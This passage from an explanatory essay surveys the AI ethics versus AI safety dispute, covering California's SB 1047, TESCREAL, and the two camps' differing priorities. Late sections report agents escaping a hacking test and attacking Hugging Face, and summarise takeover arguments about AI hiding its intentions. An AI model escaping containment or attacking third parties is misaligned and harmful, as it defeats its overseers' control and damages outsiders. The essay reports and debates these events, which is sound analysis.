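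Other groups and people who worry about present harms did join. The June supporters included California's branch of the Service Employees International Union, the Latino Community Foundation and the progressive group Indivisible. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, which defend civil liberties, offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. By the end of the campaign, the sponsors also listed as backers the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and more than 180 artists.

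Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, collected more than 7,300 signatures asking Governor Gavin Newsom to sign California's AI safety bill. When he vetoed it on 29 September 2024, the group's director, Nicole Gill, called the decision a giveaway to "Big Tech" and said AI tools already threatened democracy, civil rights and the environment (Accountable Tech's *Statement on Gov. Newsom’s Veto of California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024)). The bill would have done little to address those threats directly. Gill seems to have supported it because it would have held the same companies to account, and because she wanted to prevent "other catastrophic harms".

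The coalition was partly a package deal, because the bill combined safety rules with CalCompute, a public computing cloud for researchers and smaller firms. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) gives the loss of CalCompute as much emphasis as the loss of the safety rules. Some supporters probably wanted different measures that happened to be in the same bill, rather than the same measure for different reasons, as in an incompletely theorized agreement. Such a coalition can pass a law just as well, but it can fall apart if legislators remove the measure one side wanted.

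### Whistleblowers

Whistleblower protection is the best example of a measure that both camps had sought independently, but it is missing from all three lists. SB 1047 would have let employees of AI developers report dangerous models to the authorities without retaliation. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) traces each camp's demand for this protection. In 2021, Google employees called for better protection after the company fired the leaders of its Ethical AI team, including Gebru. That year Ifeoma Ozoma, who wrote a handbook for tech whistleblowers, helped sponsor a California law that lets workers speak about discrimination and harassment even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

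In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google asked for similar protection in a letter. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI over safety and believed that advanced AI could contribute to human extinction. The letter lists risks ranging from deeper inequality to the loss of control over AI. The signers pointed out that existing law mainly protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

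An employee who discovers that a model discriminates and one who discovers that it deceives its testers both need a lawful way to report what they know and protection from being sacked for it. Whistleblower protections can help both employees without anyone having to decide which discovery matters more. According to The Markup, Meta, Microsoft and Google, which opposed the bill, barely mentioned its whistleblower protections in their long letters to legislators and concentrated on the testing rules.

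### Who opposed SB 1047

Most of the registered opponents were business groups, such as the California Chamber of Commerce. The chamber objected that the bill regulated AI technology instead of its high-risk applications. Gebru and colleagues had rejected this position in Europe, where they argued that rules for applications can't repair flaws in the underlying model. Prominent ethicists and the safety groups therefore agreed that the law should apply to developers of general models, while much of the industry opposed this.

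Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was the most awkward opponent because its foundation had signed the European brief and it has long campaigned against the dominance of large technology companies. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warns that the bill would strengthen that dominance by harming open-source developers, and would make AI "less safe — not more". Mozilla objected in particular that the state board overseeing the computing thresholds would have no legal duty to update them as AI proved safe.

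Legislators had tried to address such complaints. They limited the shutdown requirement to models under the developer's own control, so developers would not have to build a remote switch into open models that others downloaded. Wiener also added a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model (Carnegie Endowment (2024)). Above it, whoever did the fine-tuning, rather than the original developer, would be responsible for the modified version. Mozilla welcomed many of the changes but still opposed the bill. The Carnegie Endowment cautions that the debate about open and closed models isn't a simple binary either. It notes that critics in civil society and the public sector, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, shared the industry's worry.

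So two organisations could both want to curb Big Tech and still take opposite sides. Accountable Tech supported a law that Meta, Google and OpenAI were fighting, while Mozilla opposed it because it thought those companies could afford to comply more easily than their smaller rivals.

Newsom's worry about smaller, specialised models overlaps with the ethicists' view of risk, since Gebru and colleagues had wanted Europe to regulate mundane statistical models as well as chatbots. But his veto left the largest models without the rules legislators had passed, and did not give ethicists the broader law they would have preferred.

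The episode also weakens Arnold and Toner's claim that lobbyists win because of the feud. They published it in August 2024, as the bill approached its final vote. The state senate had already passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and by September its backers included trade unions, women's organisations and safety researchers. It failed because the governor sided with its opponents. Support from the ethics institutes might have changed his mind, but the record contains no evidence that the bill failed for lack of it.

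### A common opponent and a common programme

Wiener and two of the three original sponsors tried again in 2025 with SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that a large coalition of civil society, labour and safety groups supported it, along with Anthropic, which had offered to support SB 1047 only if legislators changed it. On paper this was the broadest alliance of the three campaigns, but legislators also weakened the bill, which makes a broad coalition easier to assemble. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let developers withhold from the public their risk assessments of models used internally.

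Congress also considered a moratorium on state AI laws that year, and opposing it required even less agreement. People who wanted California to regulate the most powerful models and people who wanted Colorado to regulate hiring software would both have lost under the moratorium, so they could oppose it together without agreeing on what any state should do. The Senate voted to strike it from a budget bill in the summer of 2025. Beyond the existence of a common opponent, we can infer almost nothing from victories like this about whether the winners want the same laws.

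At least one group, Accountable Tech, did have both. It issued a statement when the Senate rejected the moratorium, and eleven days earlier it had praised New York's senate for passing the RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models. Its main concern is what technology companies do to democracy today, but it had now campaigned for safety laws like this one in two states.

### Calls for a wider alliance

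Some advocates want more than agreements on single measures. They argue that ethicists and safety researchers already share an opponent, the few companies that decide what AI to build and when to release it without asking the people who bear the risk. These companies, they say, are either using the promise of superintelligence to excuse the damage their faulty products do, if AI is much less capable than they claim, or risking everyone's lives, if it is close to superintelligence. In both cases, these advocates want to take away the companies' power to decide alone by slowing research, countering hype and mobilising the public.

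An advantage of this argument is that nobody has to settle how capable AI will become. Ethicists would also bring long experience of debunking exaggerated claims, and safety researchers would bring a reason to restrict dangerous research before it leads to products, an approach ethicists have explored less. Supporters point out that a smaller and poorer coalition has held back solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for at least a decade. But that coalition did not face an industry with billions of dollars in annual revenue, and its own researchers did not work for the companies it wanted to stop.

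People who agree that a few companies have too much power can still want opposite remedies. Mozilla would like everyone to have access to advanced models, while others want to stop anyone from building them. People who think a single copy in the wrong hands could be catastrophic fear open access, and those who think superintelligence is a marketing slogan see little reason for a ban.

Häggström considers how the debate would look if the two camps and the accelerationists had to form two sides. Each of the three possible pairings has its supporters:

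- **Ethics and accelerationism against safety.** At a public debate in June 2023 about whether AI poses an existential risk, the ethicist Melanie Mitchell and Meta's Yann LeCun argued against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark.
- **Safety and accelerationism against ethics.** Émile Torres argues that both movements have the same roots in futurist thought, and that safety advocates will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they have made it safe.
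- **Ethics and safety against accelerationism.** Häggström prefers this one, because both camps want caution and accelerationists play down the concerns of both.

At first he thought the second pairing was absurd, but Torres's arguments helped him understand it. The heads of the leading labs signed the extinction statement and kept racing to build more powerful systems. He still objects to how Torres and Gebru argue the point, and ends his essay by calling on ethicists and safety researchers to unite.

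The accelerationists also seem to favour the third pairing. Arnold and Toner describe a venture capitalist's manifesto, popular in Silicon Valley, that lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" under the heading "The Enemy".

Who agrees with whom depends on the question. Ethicists who doubt that AI could wipe out humanity agree with LeCun on that point. Some safety researchers are closer to the companies than to Torres on whether anyone should want superintelligence at all. Gebru and Hendrycks signed the same document on developers' responsibility for flaws in their models.

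## The case that the divide is real

Gebru and Hendrycks signed the same demands without becoming allies, and some prominent people on the ethics side don't want an alliance. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, gave a historical reason in *Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical* (2023), after journalists asked her about the "schism" between AI ethics and AI safety. In the opening, which OODA Loop reprints, she wrote that a schism is a break in something that used to be whole, so the word implies that the two fields were once one.

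Bender is right about the history, because the two fields grew out of different subjects. Outsiders have often missed this. According to Häggström, Scott Aaronson thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms until a few months before he told a Texas audience that the two communities despised each other. But fields with separate origins can later overlap, as chemistry and biology do in biochemistry.

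Bender also rejects the two-camp story. Most of its critics think the camps are closer than journalists suggest, but she thinks they are too far apart to count as two sides of one debate. In her view, the AI ethics group studies actual harms, while the AI safety group spreads fears "inspired by fantasies".

### Why a common enemy is not enough

Bender hosts the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 with Alex Hanna, director of research at DAIR. In a May 2026 episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, they and the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal watched a panel on AI's existential threat that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted with Max Tegmark. Sanders said that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". Bender, Hanna and Maréchal share his distrust of the AI industry, but the panel dismayed them.

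Maréchal accused people in Washington of assuming that effective altruists must be their allies because both oppose the technology right. Effective altruists are also pouring money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, she said, which gives progressives a motive to overlook their differences. She also thought that stories about rogue AI excuse the people who build, sell and profit from it, whereas nobody in debates about nuclear weapons imagines that the bombs make the decisions.

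The second objection doesn't fit this panel well. Sanders blamed the companies, and another speaker, David Krueger, said they were deliberately designing systems to act without human oversight. Bender noticed that Krueger seemed to hold companies accountable, and called this part of what made his argument insidious. So she would refuse the alliance even when both sides blame the same companies, because she thinks the danger the other side warns about is imaginary.

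### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the beliefs behind AI safety as well as its predictions. In a 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, they ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. Their answer is a group of seven movements whose initials spell TESCREAL:

- **Transhumanism** wants technology to enhance human beings.
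- **Extropianism** and **cosmism** want humanity to settle space and create new kinds of minds.
- **Singularitarianism** expects a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- **Rationalism** is a community, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to reason better.
- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism** are the movements described earlier.

Their argument has four steps:

1. Engineers can test a system built for a particular task, but they can't test whether an undefined, all-purpose system is safe.
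2. Much of the desire to build one comes from the TESCREAL movements, which inherited from twentieth-century eugenics the idea of ranking people by intelligence.
3. These movements expect the same technology to bring either paradise or extinction, so fear of a bad superintelligence becomes a reason to build a good one first.
4. The language of "safety" then helps companies to avoid responsibility for the harm they do to marginalised people now.

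They conclude that researchers should build systems with a defined purpose. The third step explains why Torres distrusts even safety advocates who want to slow AI down.

The first step doesn't depend on anyone's ancestry and is the easiest to accept. A safety researcher who worries that a capable model might behave well only during tests could agree with it. The behaviour of the AI companies' leaders, who signed the extinction statement and kept racing, gives the third step some support, but that step fits people who campaign for a pause much less well.

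One reply to the second step is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, but that is no reason to doubt the racial bias that auditors now find using correlations. History can still matter to someone deciding whom to trust, but then the evidence has to be about the people she would work with, some of whom never joined the movement, rather than about its founders.

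In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan likewise agrees that the label helps outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely and Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both expect the future to become very strange very quickly, just as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

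When Yoshua Bengio wrote about rogue AI in May 2023, Gebru tweeted that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with TESCREAL, and noted that he prominently cited Nick Bostrom (People of Color in Tech (2023)). But the citation shows only that he found Bostrom's arguments relevant. Matthew Butterick, the copyright lawyer, also fears a failure of alignment and has no obvious tie to TESCREAL.

Fear of extinction doesn't require longtermism either. Häggström still believes in longtermism but has become less keen to use it in public debate, because it is simpler to say that AI might kill us and the people we love within years.

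Häggström calls the paper "grievance archaeology", but he does something similar. Since he thinks ethicists rarely give good reasons for dismissing existential risk, he looks for psychological explanations. He suggests that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone equally. He labels this speculation, but it faces the same objection as Gebru and Torres's argument, because a belief that suits someone's politics may still be true.

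### A community that checks its own work

Other critics have looked at how the AI safety community works now. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues describe it as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They studied four of its practices: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

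They illustrate these with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and chooses a career that might reduce AI risk. At work she builds language models, and in the evenings she reads papers posted on the community's forums. Eventually she realises that the community is also influencing industry, universities, journalists and governments. Money also helped the community gain influence. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded many of its projects through the FTX Future Fund, which closed when his company went bankrupt.

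It is risky for people who share a moral conviction to also decide what counts as evidence for it. If most reviewers of an extinction forecast joined the community because they feared extinction, they may miss errors that an outsider would catch.

People working on safety have partly conceded this. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a proposed code of conduct from July 2026, acknowledges the risk of an "epistemic monoculture" and would require researchers to document their claims and publish their materials so that outsiders could challenge them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that safety researchers escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths.

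Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left AI ethics out of their study, so they can't show that safety is more insular than ethics, which also has its own conferences, funders and shared values. Still, their account helps explain why the divide persists, since people who find their friends, jobs and reading through one community have little reason to look at another.

### The disagreement about facts

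Brennan thinks the real dispute between Torres and the longtermists is factual. Someone who believes that AI might cause extinction within thirty years will worry more about AI than about climate change, whatever their philosophy. Häggström agrees that the central question is whether the risk is real. He sets out the case for it in three premises:

1. People can build a machine far better than themselves at the skills needed to take over the world.
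2. They could do so fairly soon.
3. Unless its makers give it goals that closely match human values, it may develop very different ones and put them first.

For the first premise, Häggström argues that evolution produced human minds by crude trial and error and is very unlikely to have found the best possible design. The third premise rests on two ideas from Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant machine could pursue a pointless goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, nearly every goal gives a machine reasons to keep itself running, acquire resources and hide its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them. Häggström admits that nobody has proved the third premise.

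Bender's reply is more substantial than his remark about ethicists' weak arguments suggests. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an encyclopedia article, she argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that salespeople group separate, purpose-built systems such as chess programs, translation software and chatbots together to suggest a single flexible mind. Language models, in her view, only manipulate the form of language. People imagine a mind behind the text because that is how they understand one another, and they did the same with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966. She adds that high test scores do not show that a system can reason.

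These points count against the idea that a chatbot understands or feels, but less so against Häggström's premises, which are about what a system can do. A chess program has no mind, but it beats the people who wrote it. Her picture of separate systems is also outdated, because a single language model can now hold a conversation, write software and break into computers.

Maréchal's version of the argument has a similar gap. She doubted that machines could replace everything she does at work, such as mentoring people and negotiating between them. She may be right, but an AI wouldn't need to be a good mentor to escape its operators' control.

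### The sceptics after July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was the kind of event that might have brought the two sides' estimates closer together, but most of the critics who commented publicly did not change theirs.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who was a safety engineer at OpenAI, blamed the company for neglecting basic engineering practices that could have prevented the attack. In *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she calls the rogue AI story a "convenient framing" that lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making its models look unstoppable. The social scientist Hannes Cools told NPR that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and that the system had followed its instructions (WNYC's *OpenAI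 blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*). The critic who writes Cybernetic Forests titled an essay on the attack *Models Don't Go Rogue*.

Scott Alexander thought that such replies missed the point. He wrote in *The Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI had told its model to solve a problem and presumably had not thought to add that it shouldn't attack another company to get the answer. Safety researchers call it misalignment when a system carries out its instructions by means nobody wanted.

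These two accounts are compatible, because a company can be negligent in testing a system that then does something its makers never intended. But they lead to different predictions. If Khlaaf is right that ordinary engineering would have prevented the escapes, companies that do it properly should see no more of them. If agents keep escaping from well-built test environments, negligence will be a much weaker explanation.

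Some people found a position in between. Oliver Buckley, a professor of cyber security, said that the model "didn't 'go rogue' in the sci-fi sense", but that the attack felt different from earlier uses of AI in hacking because the model had treated the internet as one more obstacle (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*). *On flocks*, from Cybernetic Forests, also gives some ground, with its writer "kind of done with the stochastic parrot framing" for AI agents. The remark led to a public exchange with Bender, which the writer attributes more to confusion than to real disagreement. Dropping the phrase does not mean accepting that agents might take over the world.

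A handful of public statements can't show what ethicists in general think. People who have argued for years that talk of rogue AI is hype are also the least likely to change their minds within months. The attack made it harder to deny that agents can escape human control on a small scale, but it did much less to settle whether they could do so permanently, which is the possibility the sceptics most firmly reject.

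### Whose interests come first

Agreement about the facts would not end the dispute. Suppose researchers solved the alignment problem, so that every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. Häggström's worst fear would be gone, but AI would still help an employer monitor workers every minute of the day or a government find its critics. Some safety researchers worry about this too, but for Bender it is the central problem. She endorses Ali Alkhatib's definition of AI as an ideological project that moves authority away from individuals and towards centralised power.

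In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro ask whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the wealthy white man, as if he were all of humanity. They suspect that AI safety does the same when it promises to protect everyone. Their best evidence is the safety frameworks in which AI companies set out which dangers would make them act. These focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, however many people it harms, although Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover it.

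They also used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of papers and overtook ethics in 2025.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 | 77 |

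Silva and Oduro's definitions partly account for the zero. The definitions assign most work on social bias in language models to ethics, so a paper on racism in chatbots would rarely count as safety. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this problem and offer three measures meant to avoid it, but one of them, how often safety papers mention race, still depends on which papers the definitions count as safety. They also read only titles and abstracts. Even among the ethics papers, only 1.8 per cent name Black communities.

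Their figures on race are more persuasive. Of the 254 papers across both fields that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others had found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harmed speakers of African American English. A filter that silences the people it should protect fails at both fairness and safety, but almost nobody on the safety side was treating it as their problem.

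Extinction would kill Black people too, as one reply to Silva and Oduro points out, but that doesn't answer their complaint about thresholds, because a company could follow its framework perfectly while its products disadvantaged Black people for decades. Silva and Oduro do weaken their case by quoting Geoffrey Hinton on extinction and bias but leaving out his remark that people must confront bias urgently. Häggström criticised Gebru and Torres for the same omission.

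In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose defining the field as all work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include work on racial bias. They acknowledge that this is in tension with the way many safety researchers and organisations talk. A new definition might make cooperation easier, but it wouldn't by itself redirect funding or change a company's thresholds.

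Funding is a large part of the dispute. AlgorithmWatch says Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research. It also argues that treating superintelligence as inevitable makes it seem more urgent than democracy, the environment or holding companies to account.

People in AI safety often want to work with AI companies, and some take jobs there, because they think whoever builds the most powerful AI will decide how safe it is. This looks like joining the other side to someone who thinks the companies' power is the problem. Some ethicists also work with companies, as Obermeyer's team did to fix the health-care algorithm, and some safety advocates refuse to. So the disagreement about working with companies is real, but it exists within both fields as well as between them.

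### Who makes the invitation

If the case for a false dichotomy came equally from both sides, that would be some evidence of goodwill on both. Ten of the main texts that deny the dichotomy or call for cooperation sort as follows:

| Text | Authors' background | Nearest side |
|---|---|---|
| Baum, 2016 | Researcher on global catastrophes | Safety |
| Alexander, 2022 | Blogger who fears uncontrollable AI | Safety |
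| Piper, 2022 | Journalist at Vox | Neither |
| Brauner and Chan, 2023 | Academics who helped to organise the extinction statement | Safety |
| Sætra and Danaher, 2023 | Academics writing in the journal *AI and Ethics* | Ethics |
| Tokson and colleagues, 2024 | Law professors | Neither |
| Häggström, 2024 | Mathematician whose "true heart" is in safety | Safety |
| Arnold and Toner, 2024 | Policy researchers at Georgetown University | Neither |
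| Bristow and colleagues, 2024 | An independent researcher and academics at King's College London and Loyola University Chicago | Neither |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, one also at Google DeepMind | Both |

Four of the ten invitations come from the safety side and only one from the ethics side. Even that classification is generous, since Sætra and Danaher are academic ethicists rather than campaigners against present harms. The other five come from people who belong to both fields or neither. Someone else might choose different texts or classify a name or two differently, but it would be hard to find enough invitations from the ethics side to reverse the pattern. The best-known refusals come from ethicists such as Bender, Gebru and Hanna.

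*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, by a member of the safety community, jokes about the same pattern. In the joke, ethicists and accelerationists each hate the safety people for seeming to be friends with their enemies, while the safety people "want to be friends with both".

The authors' background does not refute their arguments, just as Galton's does not refute statistics. But it does suggest that the offer to agree that both risks matter requires a bigger concession from one side than from the other. A safety researcher who agrees usually concedes nothing, because she already believes that biased software harms people, while an ethicist who thinks extinction from AI is a fantasy would have to concede the main point in dispute.

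The European brief of 2023 avoided that cost by leaving extinction out.
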